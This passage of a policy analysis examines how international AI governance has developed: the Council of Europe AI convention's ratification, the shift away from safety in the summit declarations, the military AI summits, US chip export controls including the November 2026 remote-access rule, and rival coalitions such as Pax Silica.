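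Two parties could therefore treat the same model very differently and both plausibly claim to comply. The convention offers little guidance on what is allowed to a company selling that model in several countries.

### Not yet in force

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatures and one ratification, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Even if four more signatories ratified it in December, the waiting period after the fifth ratification would delay its entry into force until at least April 2027.

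Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU declared that it would apply the convention's duties to companies through the AI Act, so European companies should notice little change.

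The United States, then under President Joe Biden, and the UK signed on the first day, but neither has ratified. Overheid.nl lists no declaration from either about companies, so they have not publicly committed to one approach or the other.

None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, and the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. The three required ratifications from member states will therefore probably come from the 15 that have signed, which range from the UK and Ukraine to Andorra and San Marino. Ratification by three of the smallest, together with Uruguay and the EU, would bring the convention into force without any commitment from the countries that build the most advanced AI.

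### Could China and India join?

China and India cannot currently join because only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the states that took part in the negotiations may sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite other states, but every existing party must agree. A single party could therefore keep China out, and this becomes more likely as more of China's rivals ratify.

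China would also have trouble accepting the convention's terms. States that join must try to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. China's Communist Party explicitly rejects the separation of powers. The preamble also opposes the use of AI for repressive purposes, including unlawful surveillance and censorship, and Beijing would probably read this as criticism of China.

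India is a democracy and would be a more natural candidate, but it has long refused to join the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, partly because India had no role in drafting it. The same objection would apply to the AI convention. Joining would do little to hurt India's ability to compete in AI, since the convention does not limit how powerful a model anyone may build.

Neither country has turned down an offer, so their absence is not evidence that competition makes them unwilling to accept binding limits.

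### Breadth against depth

Treaties with looser duties often attract more states, and critics think the Council of Europe loosened the convention too much to gain signatories. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously adopted an opinion that called the treatment of companies "a significant loophole". Karine Caunes of CAIDP, an AI policy campaign group, said she was disappointed that the text did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, which companies deploy.

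It might still have been sensible for the Europeans to accept weaker duties to keep the United States involved. The EU already had the AI Act, so a strict treaty confined to Europe would have added only a few neighbours, such as Norway and Switzerland. Most of the possible gain lay in countries further away, and GPPi says the convention's value will depend on ratifications beyond Europe. So far no country outside Europe has ratified it, and the United States has only signed it.

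Defenders can reply that a framework treaty is meant to start with few obligations. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and according to the commentary, states that leave companies alone are expected to change their approach over time. The classic precedent is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which required no cuts in harmful chemicals. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required them. The 1992 climate convention is a less encouraging precedent, because the United States joined it but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for rich countries.

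The AI convention lacks three advantages that the ozone treaty had. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica soon after governments signed the treaty, chemical companies were developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join. An AI accident might have a similar effect to the discovery of the ozone hole, but the most capable models have no obvious substitute.

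The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention is probably the closest comparison. It needed the same number of ratifications, which took more than two years to obtain, so the AI convention's slow start does not mean it has failed. The United States ratified the cybercrime convention in 2006 and has been an active member. But it did not join the first protocol, which deals with racist material online, because its constitution protects free speech.

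Stricter rules on AI companies could easily be added by protocol too. An amendment to the AI convention needs every party's acceptance, while a protocol would normally bind only the states that ratify it. European states could therefore take on stricter duties, while the United States, if it ever ratified the convention, could keep the lighter ones it negotiated in 2024.

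## AI summit declarations and the military AI summits

Since 2023 governments have held two series of AI summits, a civilian one that began at Bletchley Park in England and a military one that began in The Hague. Both have produced only non-binding declarations, so a state that did not endorse one was not refusing a binding limit. But the summits help show whether competition has weakened earlier safety commitments, because the same governments met again every year or so and could keep or drop their earlier promises.

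### Four civilian declarations

| | Severe risks | What governments undertook | US | UK | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To study the risks together and act "as appropriate" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | To work on thresholds for severe risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ministers' statement only |
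| Paris, February 2025 | None named | To keep working on transparency and false information | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None named | Nothing specific | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or because people lose control of them. They were most concerned about cyberattacks and biotechnology, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). But they resolved only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and each government could decide what was appropriate.

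At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement. China attended but joined neither. The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley governments about what could go wrong. They also agreed to work on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks become severe unless someone reduces them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

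The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Governments used it to praise the first two summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and turn to access, jobs, energy use and market concentration.

The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", while the Bletchley declaration used "risk" or "risks" 18 times. The closest the New Delhi text comes to a safety provision is a sentence recognising the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. Critics called the New Delhi declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

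If a laboratory in one of the five found that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, none of the four declarations would require its government to warn anyone or stop the release. At Bletchley, the government made a political promise to work with the others on understanding such a risk. If the Seoul ministers had finished their work, it could also check the model against an agreed threshold. Under the New Delhi text, it could use a voluntary platform of shared tests.

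### Why the US and UK stayed out in Paris

The United States declined to give its reasons for staying out of the Paris statement, as the Law Gazette noted. The best guide to them is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, and told other countries that relying on cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but fairly clearly meant it. He also addressed competition directly, saying that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Value the Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*.

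The British government had almost the opposite complaint, that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this in a letter five months later and pointed out that the UK had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Asked about American influence, a spokesman for the prime minister replied, "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

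The UK's later conduct suggests that explanation is incomplete. The UK endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not mention national security and is no clearer about global governance. It also made the same choice as the United States at all four civilian summits. The UK may have wanted to avoid an early quarrel with a new American administration, though in 2026 it endorsed a military text that the United States refused to endorse.

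### What each of the five endorsed in New Delhi

The United States, United Kingdom, European Union, China and India all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The list of endorsers grew from 86 countries on the day of its release to 90, along with the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. All 27 EU members are also listed separately. Member states had approved the earlier Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), and the EU used the same procedure for New Delhi. China endorsed the declaration although Time described it as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

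The American endorsement was surprising. The day before the declaration came out, the head of the US delegation told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Nine days before the declaration, the United States had opposed a new UN scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

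India held the declaration back for a day to collect more signatures, the Oman Observer reported. The draft of 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version, so India probably did not water down the text at the last minute to win over Washington. The Americans may have influenced earlier drafts, but by the time the delegates arrived, the text already stressed national sovereignty and voluntary measures and contained little for Washington to object to.

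Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, gave some idea of what the United States objects to when he criticised "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026); the Paris statement's title included the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". The United States also signed a separate declaration with India, in which the two promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The United States seems willing to sign a text alongside China as long as the text could not easily lead to rules or a new international body.

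### Why the subject changed

The move away from safety had begun by May 2024, so the simplest explanation, that Donald Trump returned to office and competition with China became fiercer, doesn't fit the dates well. Joe Biden was still president that month, when the Seoul texts put innovation and inclusion beside safety in their titles, and the French had already named their meeting the AI Action Summit. A cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the stock market eight months later. The United States and China were also rivals well before the summits began. The United States had imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a year before both countries endorsed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley.

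The hosts' priorities explain more. France wanted investment, and President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote €109 billion of it. India wanted computing power and useful applications for developing countries, and only one of the New Delhi summit's seven themes was the trustworthiness of AI. Time described both summits as partly trade fairs. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week in New Delhi "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

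Wider participation had a similar effect. The number of endorsing countries more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and most of the newcomers do not build frontier AI. A government in Bhutan or Senegal has good reason to care more about access to AI than about thresholds for models that only a few foreign companies can make, even though an accident with one of those models could also harm its people.

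The change of government in Washington mainly affected the tone and who signed in Paris. Kratsios welcomed the move from safety to "impact" but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic, because UN forums on AI still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

Competition played a part, but competition for investors and customers seems to have mattered more than the race to build the best model. A state in that race would want to escape limits, but the Bletchley declaration imposed none. A host courting investors, however, has a reason not to spend its summit on catastrophes, and an exporter would also rather discuss adoption. In the same speech in which he rejected global governance, Kratsios offered loans and technical volunteers to help developing countries use American AI. Fear of losing the race was present too. Hallam reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised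 in Paris to cut bureaucracy because Europe risked falling behind. But all five could endorse access and adoption, because neither required any of them to hold back.

### The military summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits still focus on military AI but have lost their most powerful supporters. The table includes a separate declaration that the United States launched at the first summit.

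| Text | States attending | States endorsing | US | UK | China | India | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 80 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Most |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Not a summit text | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Most |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 90 | More than 60 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Most |
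| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at first, later 45 | No | Yes | No | No | 22 of 27 |

States that join the American declaration promise to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, train the people who use them, test systems for their intended uses and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also included a promise of human control over every action critical to a decision on nuclear weapons, but the version that other states joined in November 2023 did not.

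The A Coruña text has more practical detail than the earlier ones. REAIM (2026) asks states to keep audit trails, report incidents within their own systems, record who is responsible for each AI-enabled operation, and consider appointing an official for responsible AI in each relevant department. It also suggests that states share methods for legal reviews, visit one another's facilities and consider crisis communication. It includes "Artificial Superintelligence", as researchers use the term, among the advances that could outpace testing. The civilian declaration in New Delhi, about two weeks later, had no comparable warning.

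The text is much vaguer on human control. AI that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the degree of human involvement should depend on factors such as the operation, training and fatigue. Suppose a system proposes 60 buildings as targets and an officer has 20 seconds to approve each one. Two armies could disagree about whether that is human judgement or a formality, and both could cite the text.

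### Who declined at A Coruña, and why

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", unwilling to limit themselves when their adversaries might not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). He added that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

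States face a prisoner's dilemma only if holding out gives them a real advantage, and it is hard to find one here. The 2026 text is not binding, even where it uses firm verbs such as "ensure" and "maintain", and its suggestions on visits and information sharing apply only where consistent with national security. The United States had written many of the same measures into its own declaration three years earlier. It had therefore already agreed to test, review and supervise any capability that refusing them in 2026 might have protected.

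Another explanation, which several delegates gave Reuters in a report carried by Dawn, is that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint texts. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore institute for international studies, mentions fears at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are the EU members missing from the list of endorsing countries in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). All five rely heavily on American protection, which fits the delegates' account, but so do Finland and Romania, which endorsed the declaration. Ukraine also endorsed it, while fighting a war in which both sides use AI.

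Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Their discomfort would explain part of the fall from more than 60 endorsements to 45, though RSIS also blames a loss of momentum after the hosts postponed the summit from 2025.

China endorsed the least detailed of the four texts, in 2023, and none since. It has said little about them, and after the Seoul summit its foreign ministry said only that it would remain open to working with others. India has endorsed none of the four. Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña text, so a Pakistani refusal cannot explain India's decision not to, though China's absence might have influenced it.

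Before the A Coruña meeting, a commission of experts set up through REAIM had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that the A Coruña text leaves out this recommendation, along with the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS was not surprised, given how nuclear-armed states had voted two months earlier on the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command. The UK, which endorsed the A Coruña text, had voted against that resolution, according to the United Nations.

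### The General Assembly resolution on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they could reach states that had not joined their summits. They sponsored a resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 and another in 2025. The resolutions cover military AI generally, including systems that analyse intelligence or plan operations, whereas the Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons.

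The Assembly adopted the second resolution by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025. The United States had supported the first but voted against the second, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The resolution set up a three-day discussion, held in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026) describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* as the first UN meeting of its kind. Three days of discussion could not have ended the United States' lead, so it must have objected to what the talks might lead to.

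India voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on two of its paragraphs. Its Permanent Mission to the UN set out its position in *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025). India holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations for it in such conflict, including when it uses AI. It also thinks the Assembly's disarmament committee should not deal with human rights law at all.

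The disagreement leaves an important legal question open, although it has nothing to do with an AI race. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the main treaty on civil and political rights, which India has joined, continues to apply in wartime except where a state lawfully suspends parts of it. If an army used AI to decide whom to detain in a conflict zone, human rights law would normally let the detainee challenge the detention in court. Humanitarian law is much less detailed on this, especially for conflicts inside one country.

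### What the declarations have produced

The civilian summits' best results are institutions. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which both test advanced models, were founded around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments then set up their own. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes, whose members have tested models together and compared their methods. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, but both kept operating after their governments' emphasis changed.

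Rivalry limited this work from the start. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries and the EU met with companies to discuss testing models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China and India had endorsed the main declaration, but neither was part of this group or helped found the later network of institutes. One sensible reason to keep such a group small is that a test of whether a model can attack a power grid could teach a rival how to do it. But this also means the institutes do little to help Washington and Beijing understand each other's models.

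The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the writing, and about 30 countries, including China and India, nominated experts to advise on it. Such reports can help governments develop law. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments adopted the climate convention. The AI report's second edition came out in early February 2026, but less than three weeks later the same governments endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

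Some critics say voluntary texts have replaced law. In the House of Lords in June 2026, one member asked whether the UK should champion binding obligations instead of voluntary commitments that had "clearly failed". The minister replied that the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the UK has signed, left states broad discretion anyway. Another member argued that any agreement depended on China and on an American government that preferred to lead the world, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

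Little evidence suggests that the summits kept governments from writing a treaty. The Council of Europe finished its convention between the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. The United States, which resists binding rules on AI, has also refused several of the voluntary texts.

A stronger criticism is that governments can drop a voluntary promise without saying so. The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds never led to an agreed set, and the plan does not appear in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. No government had to give notice of withdrawal, as a treaty would normally have required, or explain what had changed.

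## Export controls, supply-chain coalitions and competing institutions

Competition has produced a good deal of law on AI, but much of it is rules that one group of states applies against another. Almost every government could sign the summit declarations because they required so little. By contrast, a company director can go to prison for violating American chip controls, and China never consented to them. The United States is also building a coalition to protect chip supply chains, China is gathering its own partners, and the UN has bodies open to both sides.

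### How US chip controls work

Export controls are national rules that require a licence to sell or provide listed goods, software or services abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has widened the controls since, though at an irregular pace, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

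BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more generally need a licence for China. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to exports from the United States would not cover them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology or software, which in practice include nearly all advanced AI chips.

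The United States needed allies' help to control exports of chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones and needs Dutch licences to export them. According to Asia Times (2026), the first restrictions on its sales to China came in 2019 and a further round followed in October 2023. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict exports of such machines. None of the three governments published a text of the agreement, and the Dutch and Japanese governments then changed their own licensing rules.

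In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled some model weights. Some EU members would have had less access than others, which Brussels feared would disrupt the single market, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Companies and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

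### Renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose an AI company in Beijing wants to rent 2,000 H100 chips for three months from a Malaysian-owned data centre. The company would use the chips over the internet, so they would never enter China.

Until November 2026, US export law let the company use chips in Malaysia through the cloud, even though it needed a licence to import identical ones. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, and confirmed that view in 2014.

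BIS closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who sends or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. That limit equals about 760 H100s. The Beijing company's 2,000 chips total 31.6 million TPP, so the deal needs a licence. The limit is also well below what DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, used to train its V3 model in 2024, which was 2,048 chips with the same TPP as an H100.

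The company might look for a way around the rule:

- **Splitting the order.** It could rent 700 chips at each of three sites. If the sites share work through a network, the rule counts them together.
- **Using a subsidiary.** A new firm in Singapore could sign the contract, but the rule looks at the ultimate parent. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a data centre that deliberately asks no questions is still at risk.
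- **Using chips already in Malaysia.** A switch to serving Chinese customers above the threshold also needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.
- **Claiming another purpose.** The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. A company that trained a general-purpose model instead would fall outside the exemption.

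Malaysia is also one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, that now need a licence to receive any advanced chips. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status under its controls.

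The rule therefore governs a contract between a Malaysian company and a Chinese company for work done in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments were legal, so lawyers may still dispute what was allowed last year.

### Are the controls lawful?

States have long disputed how far export controls may reach beyond a country's borders. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from using American technology to help build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments said this violated international law, and the UK barred several firms from complying. Ronald Reagan lifted the measures within months. Malaysia could make the same objection today, but it has less power to resist because its data centres need chips covered by US controls.

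World trade law restricts export bans but lets states protect their essential security interests. China began a case against the US chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. The United States holds that each state judges its own security interests, a view that a WTO panel rejected in 2019 in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. China has a respectable legal argument, but no court is likely to settle its case. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to function since December 2019, so a government that loses can file an appeal that nobody will hear.

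### Do they slow Chinese developers?

Chinese companies' behaviour is good evidence that the export controls hurt them. They have paid smugglers, set up shell companies and rented chips across South-East Asia, which would make little sense if they could buy enough good chips at home. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, which is further evidence that the controls hurt, but also shows how widely they were evaded.

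The evidence on models is more mixed. Chinese laboratories have come within a few per cent of the best American systems on some tests despite having far fewer chips. Asia Times attributes part of this to two techniques that save computation. A "mixture of experts" uses only the relevant parts of a model for each question, and "sparse attention" focuses processing on the relevant parts of a text. American companies can use both techniques too, so the techniques do not explain how China would close the gap permanently. Distillation might explain more, and American officials allege that Chinese firms have used it on American models.

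Export controls may also strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, cites an Associated Press report that the controls sped up the growth of China's chipmakers and weakened Nvidia in China. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expect rough parity between the United States and China and think China could lead in large language models by 2030. But China was subsidising its chipmakers long before the 2022 controls, and nobody can observe how fast its laboratories would have moved with unlimited American chips.

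The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs without keeping them out of the leading group. They may matter less to the Chinese economy as a whole, because a factory that uses AI to spot faulty parts does not need 2,000 H100s. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, argues that the country's advantage lies in its factories and many uses for AI, and "was never about building the largest model".

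### China's countermeasures

China also has export controls, and from 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The rule copied the American claim to regulate products made abroad. China suspended it a month later in a truce with the United States, which suspended its extension of a trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

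Beijing has also tried to reduce demand for American chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. This suggests that China was not desperate for foreign chips, though the government may have accepted a few years of shortages to build a domestic industry.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the minerals, chips, energy and factories that AI needs. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, presents it as part of winning "the AI race". In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, he named innovation, market share and supply chains as three fronts.

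By mid-2026, the Pax Silica coalition had 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The UK and India are members, and the EU joined on 25 June. France had objected that the plan would "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). The European Commission replied that the founding declaration was a political statement with no legal force.

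A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's list, given in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), has ten signatories: the United States, the UK, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Some reports counted nine, following a Financial Times list that left out Singapore.

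The declaration calls on its signatories to protect "sensitive technologies", which include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing inputs whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. It also calls on them to protect "critical infrastructure", which includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories want stronger enforcement of their national rules and propose five working groups, but the declaration creates no treaty obligations. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes that the group has no common list of controlled goods and no binding system of export limits against China.

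The EU did not sign that day because the Commission did not get its member states' authorisation in time. Helberg expected it to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Several member states wanted tighter definitions because they feared, with some reason, that Washington could use vague ones to demand new restrictions. Under a vague definition, the ordinary valves that a German company makes for chip factories could count as sensitive technology. The Commission also wanted the text to include an explanation that the EU understood "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as "artificial intelligence", the term in EU law, and the final text has a footnote to that effect.

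Membership does not guarantee favourable treatment. The remote-access rule that BIS released on the day of the signing names Singapore, one of the ten, as a country with a higher than normal risk of diverting chips. American funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

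A group without a treaty can still restrict trade effectively. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to keep common lists of goods to withhold from communist countries. COCOM had no founding treaty, and each member enforced the lists through its own law. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, which gives the United States a reason to look for a smaller group. If Pax Silica's members agree on a common list, they could make it binding on companies through their own licensing systems without making any commitment under international law.

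Like-minded governments have formed groups on AI safety as well as on supply chains. Six days before the San Francisco signing, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on frontier AI. The declaration, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), promises common methods for evaluating models and early warning of serious incidents. The UK, France and Japan were among the signatories, but the United States, China, India and the EU were not. The UK had sided with the United States at each of the four civilian summits, so its signature suggests that it can join an American coalition against Chinese pressure and still support safety rules that the United States has not endorsed.

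### China's partnerships and the UN bodies

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. China said the organisation would aim to promote joint innovation, help countries with little AI, and coordinate governance. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The report does not list the countries or say whether the partnerships are binding.

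Trump and Xi had agreed in May, before these partnerships, to hold a US–China dialogue on AI. Chinese commentators nevertheless credited the partnerships with persuading Washington to talk, because news of the dialogue broke four days after them.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others once a year. Neither deals with military AI. The panel's members serve as individuals, so two Americans sit on it even though their government voted against the list of appointments.

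| | Purpose | Members | Legal force | Position of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Secure AI supply chains | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | Non-binding | US leads; UK, EU and India belong; China outside |
| San Francisco Declaration | Protect technology and infrastructure | Ten governments at signing | Non-binding | US, UK and India signed; EU did not sign on the day; China outside |
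| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Innovation, access and governance | Open to other states under China's proposal | A founding treaty would normally bind members | China leads; no known commitment from the other four |
| Shanghai partnerships | Cooperation with China on AI | China and 28 countries | Unclear | China leads; US outside |
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence | 40 individual experts | Cannot bind states | US opposed the appointments; the other four did not |
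| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss civilian AI governance | Open to all UN members | Cannot bind states | Open to all five |

The UN has the widest membership but the least power, and Chatham House argues that it cannot override states on technology and lacks the speed and expertise to keep up. Chatham House also finds that access to chips, data and computing is the first priority for many developing countries. These countries have good reason to attend UN meetings, but they will get their data centres from the United States or China. Both powers can offer partners access without asking them to limit what they build, and a country that depends on either may hesitate to support limits that its supplier opposes.

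### India between the groups

India was not among Pax Silica's first members but signed in February 2026, in the week it hosted the AI summit in New Delhi. Helberg said there that the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. India also signed the San Francisco text. But it belongs to BRICS, which includes China and Russia. BRICS leaders called in July 2025 for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Many middle powers are "joining everything", according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute cited by Science and Technology Daily.

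India gives up little by doing this because none of these texts is binding. Membership of the American group might also protect India's supply of chips, which the 2025 Diffusion Rule would have capped. India is not among the five countries in the new rule, though Singapore's treatment shows that membership does not guarantee protection. India also has its own reason to fear dependence on China, whose restrictions on rare-earth magnets disrupted Indian carmakers in 2025.

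India would face a harder choice if Pax Silica adopted a common control list. It would have to restrict exports to China and risk losing Chinese materials, or refuse and risk losing American chips. India's record suggests it would bargain for exceptions. It has stayed out of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for more than fifty years, but in 2008 it agreed to put its civilian reactors under international inspection, and in return the main nuclear suppliers lifted a ban on trade with it.

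### Bargaining power or containment

The nuclear bargain with India shows how a trade restriction can lead to a binding limit. Suppliers withheld nuclear trade from India, then offered it in exchange for inspections. The bargain came more than three decades after India's first nuclear test, and India kept its weapons. Similarly, the United States could offer China more chips in exchange for limits on the most dangerous AI development, and the chips might help to verify the deal.

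So far Washington has used its export controls to obtain things other than limits on China's AI. In 2025 it allowed sales of the H20 to resume while it was settling a dispute over rare-earth magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the two. Trump later approved sales of the more powerful H200 on condition that the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Washington could still tie the controls to limits on AI, since the Treasury, whose secretary was to lead the AI dialogue with China, helped write the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

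Critics of the export controls think the controls convince Beijing that any agreement would be used to contain China. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, says the United States wants global rules that would keep other countries permanently at a disadvantage. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by warning against "exclusive blocs". Such statements are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe, because Beijing would make them regardless of what its leaders privately thought.

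China's conduct only partly supports the critics. The chip controls have evidently not stopped China from talking. It endorsed the Bletchley declaration while they were in force, and Xi met Trump and spoke of keeping AI under human control on the day the remote-access rule took effect. But neither the declaration nor the meeting required China to give anything up.

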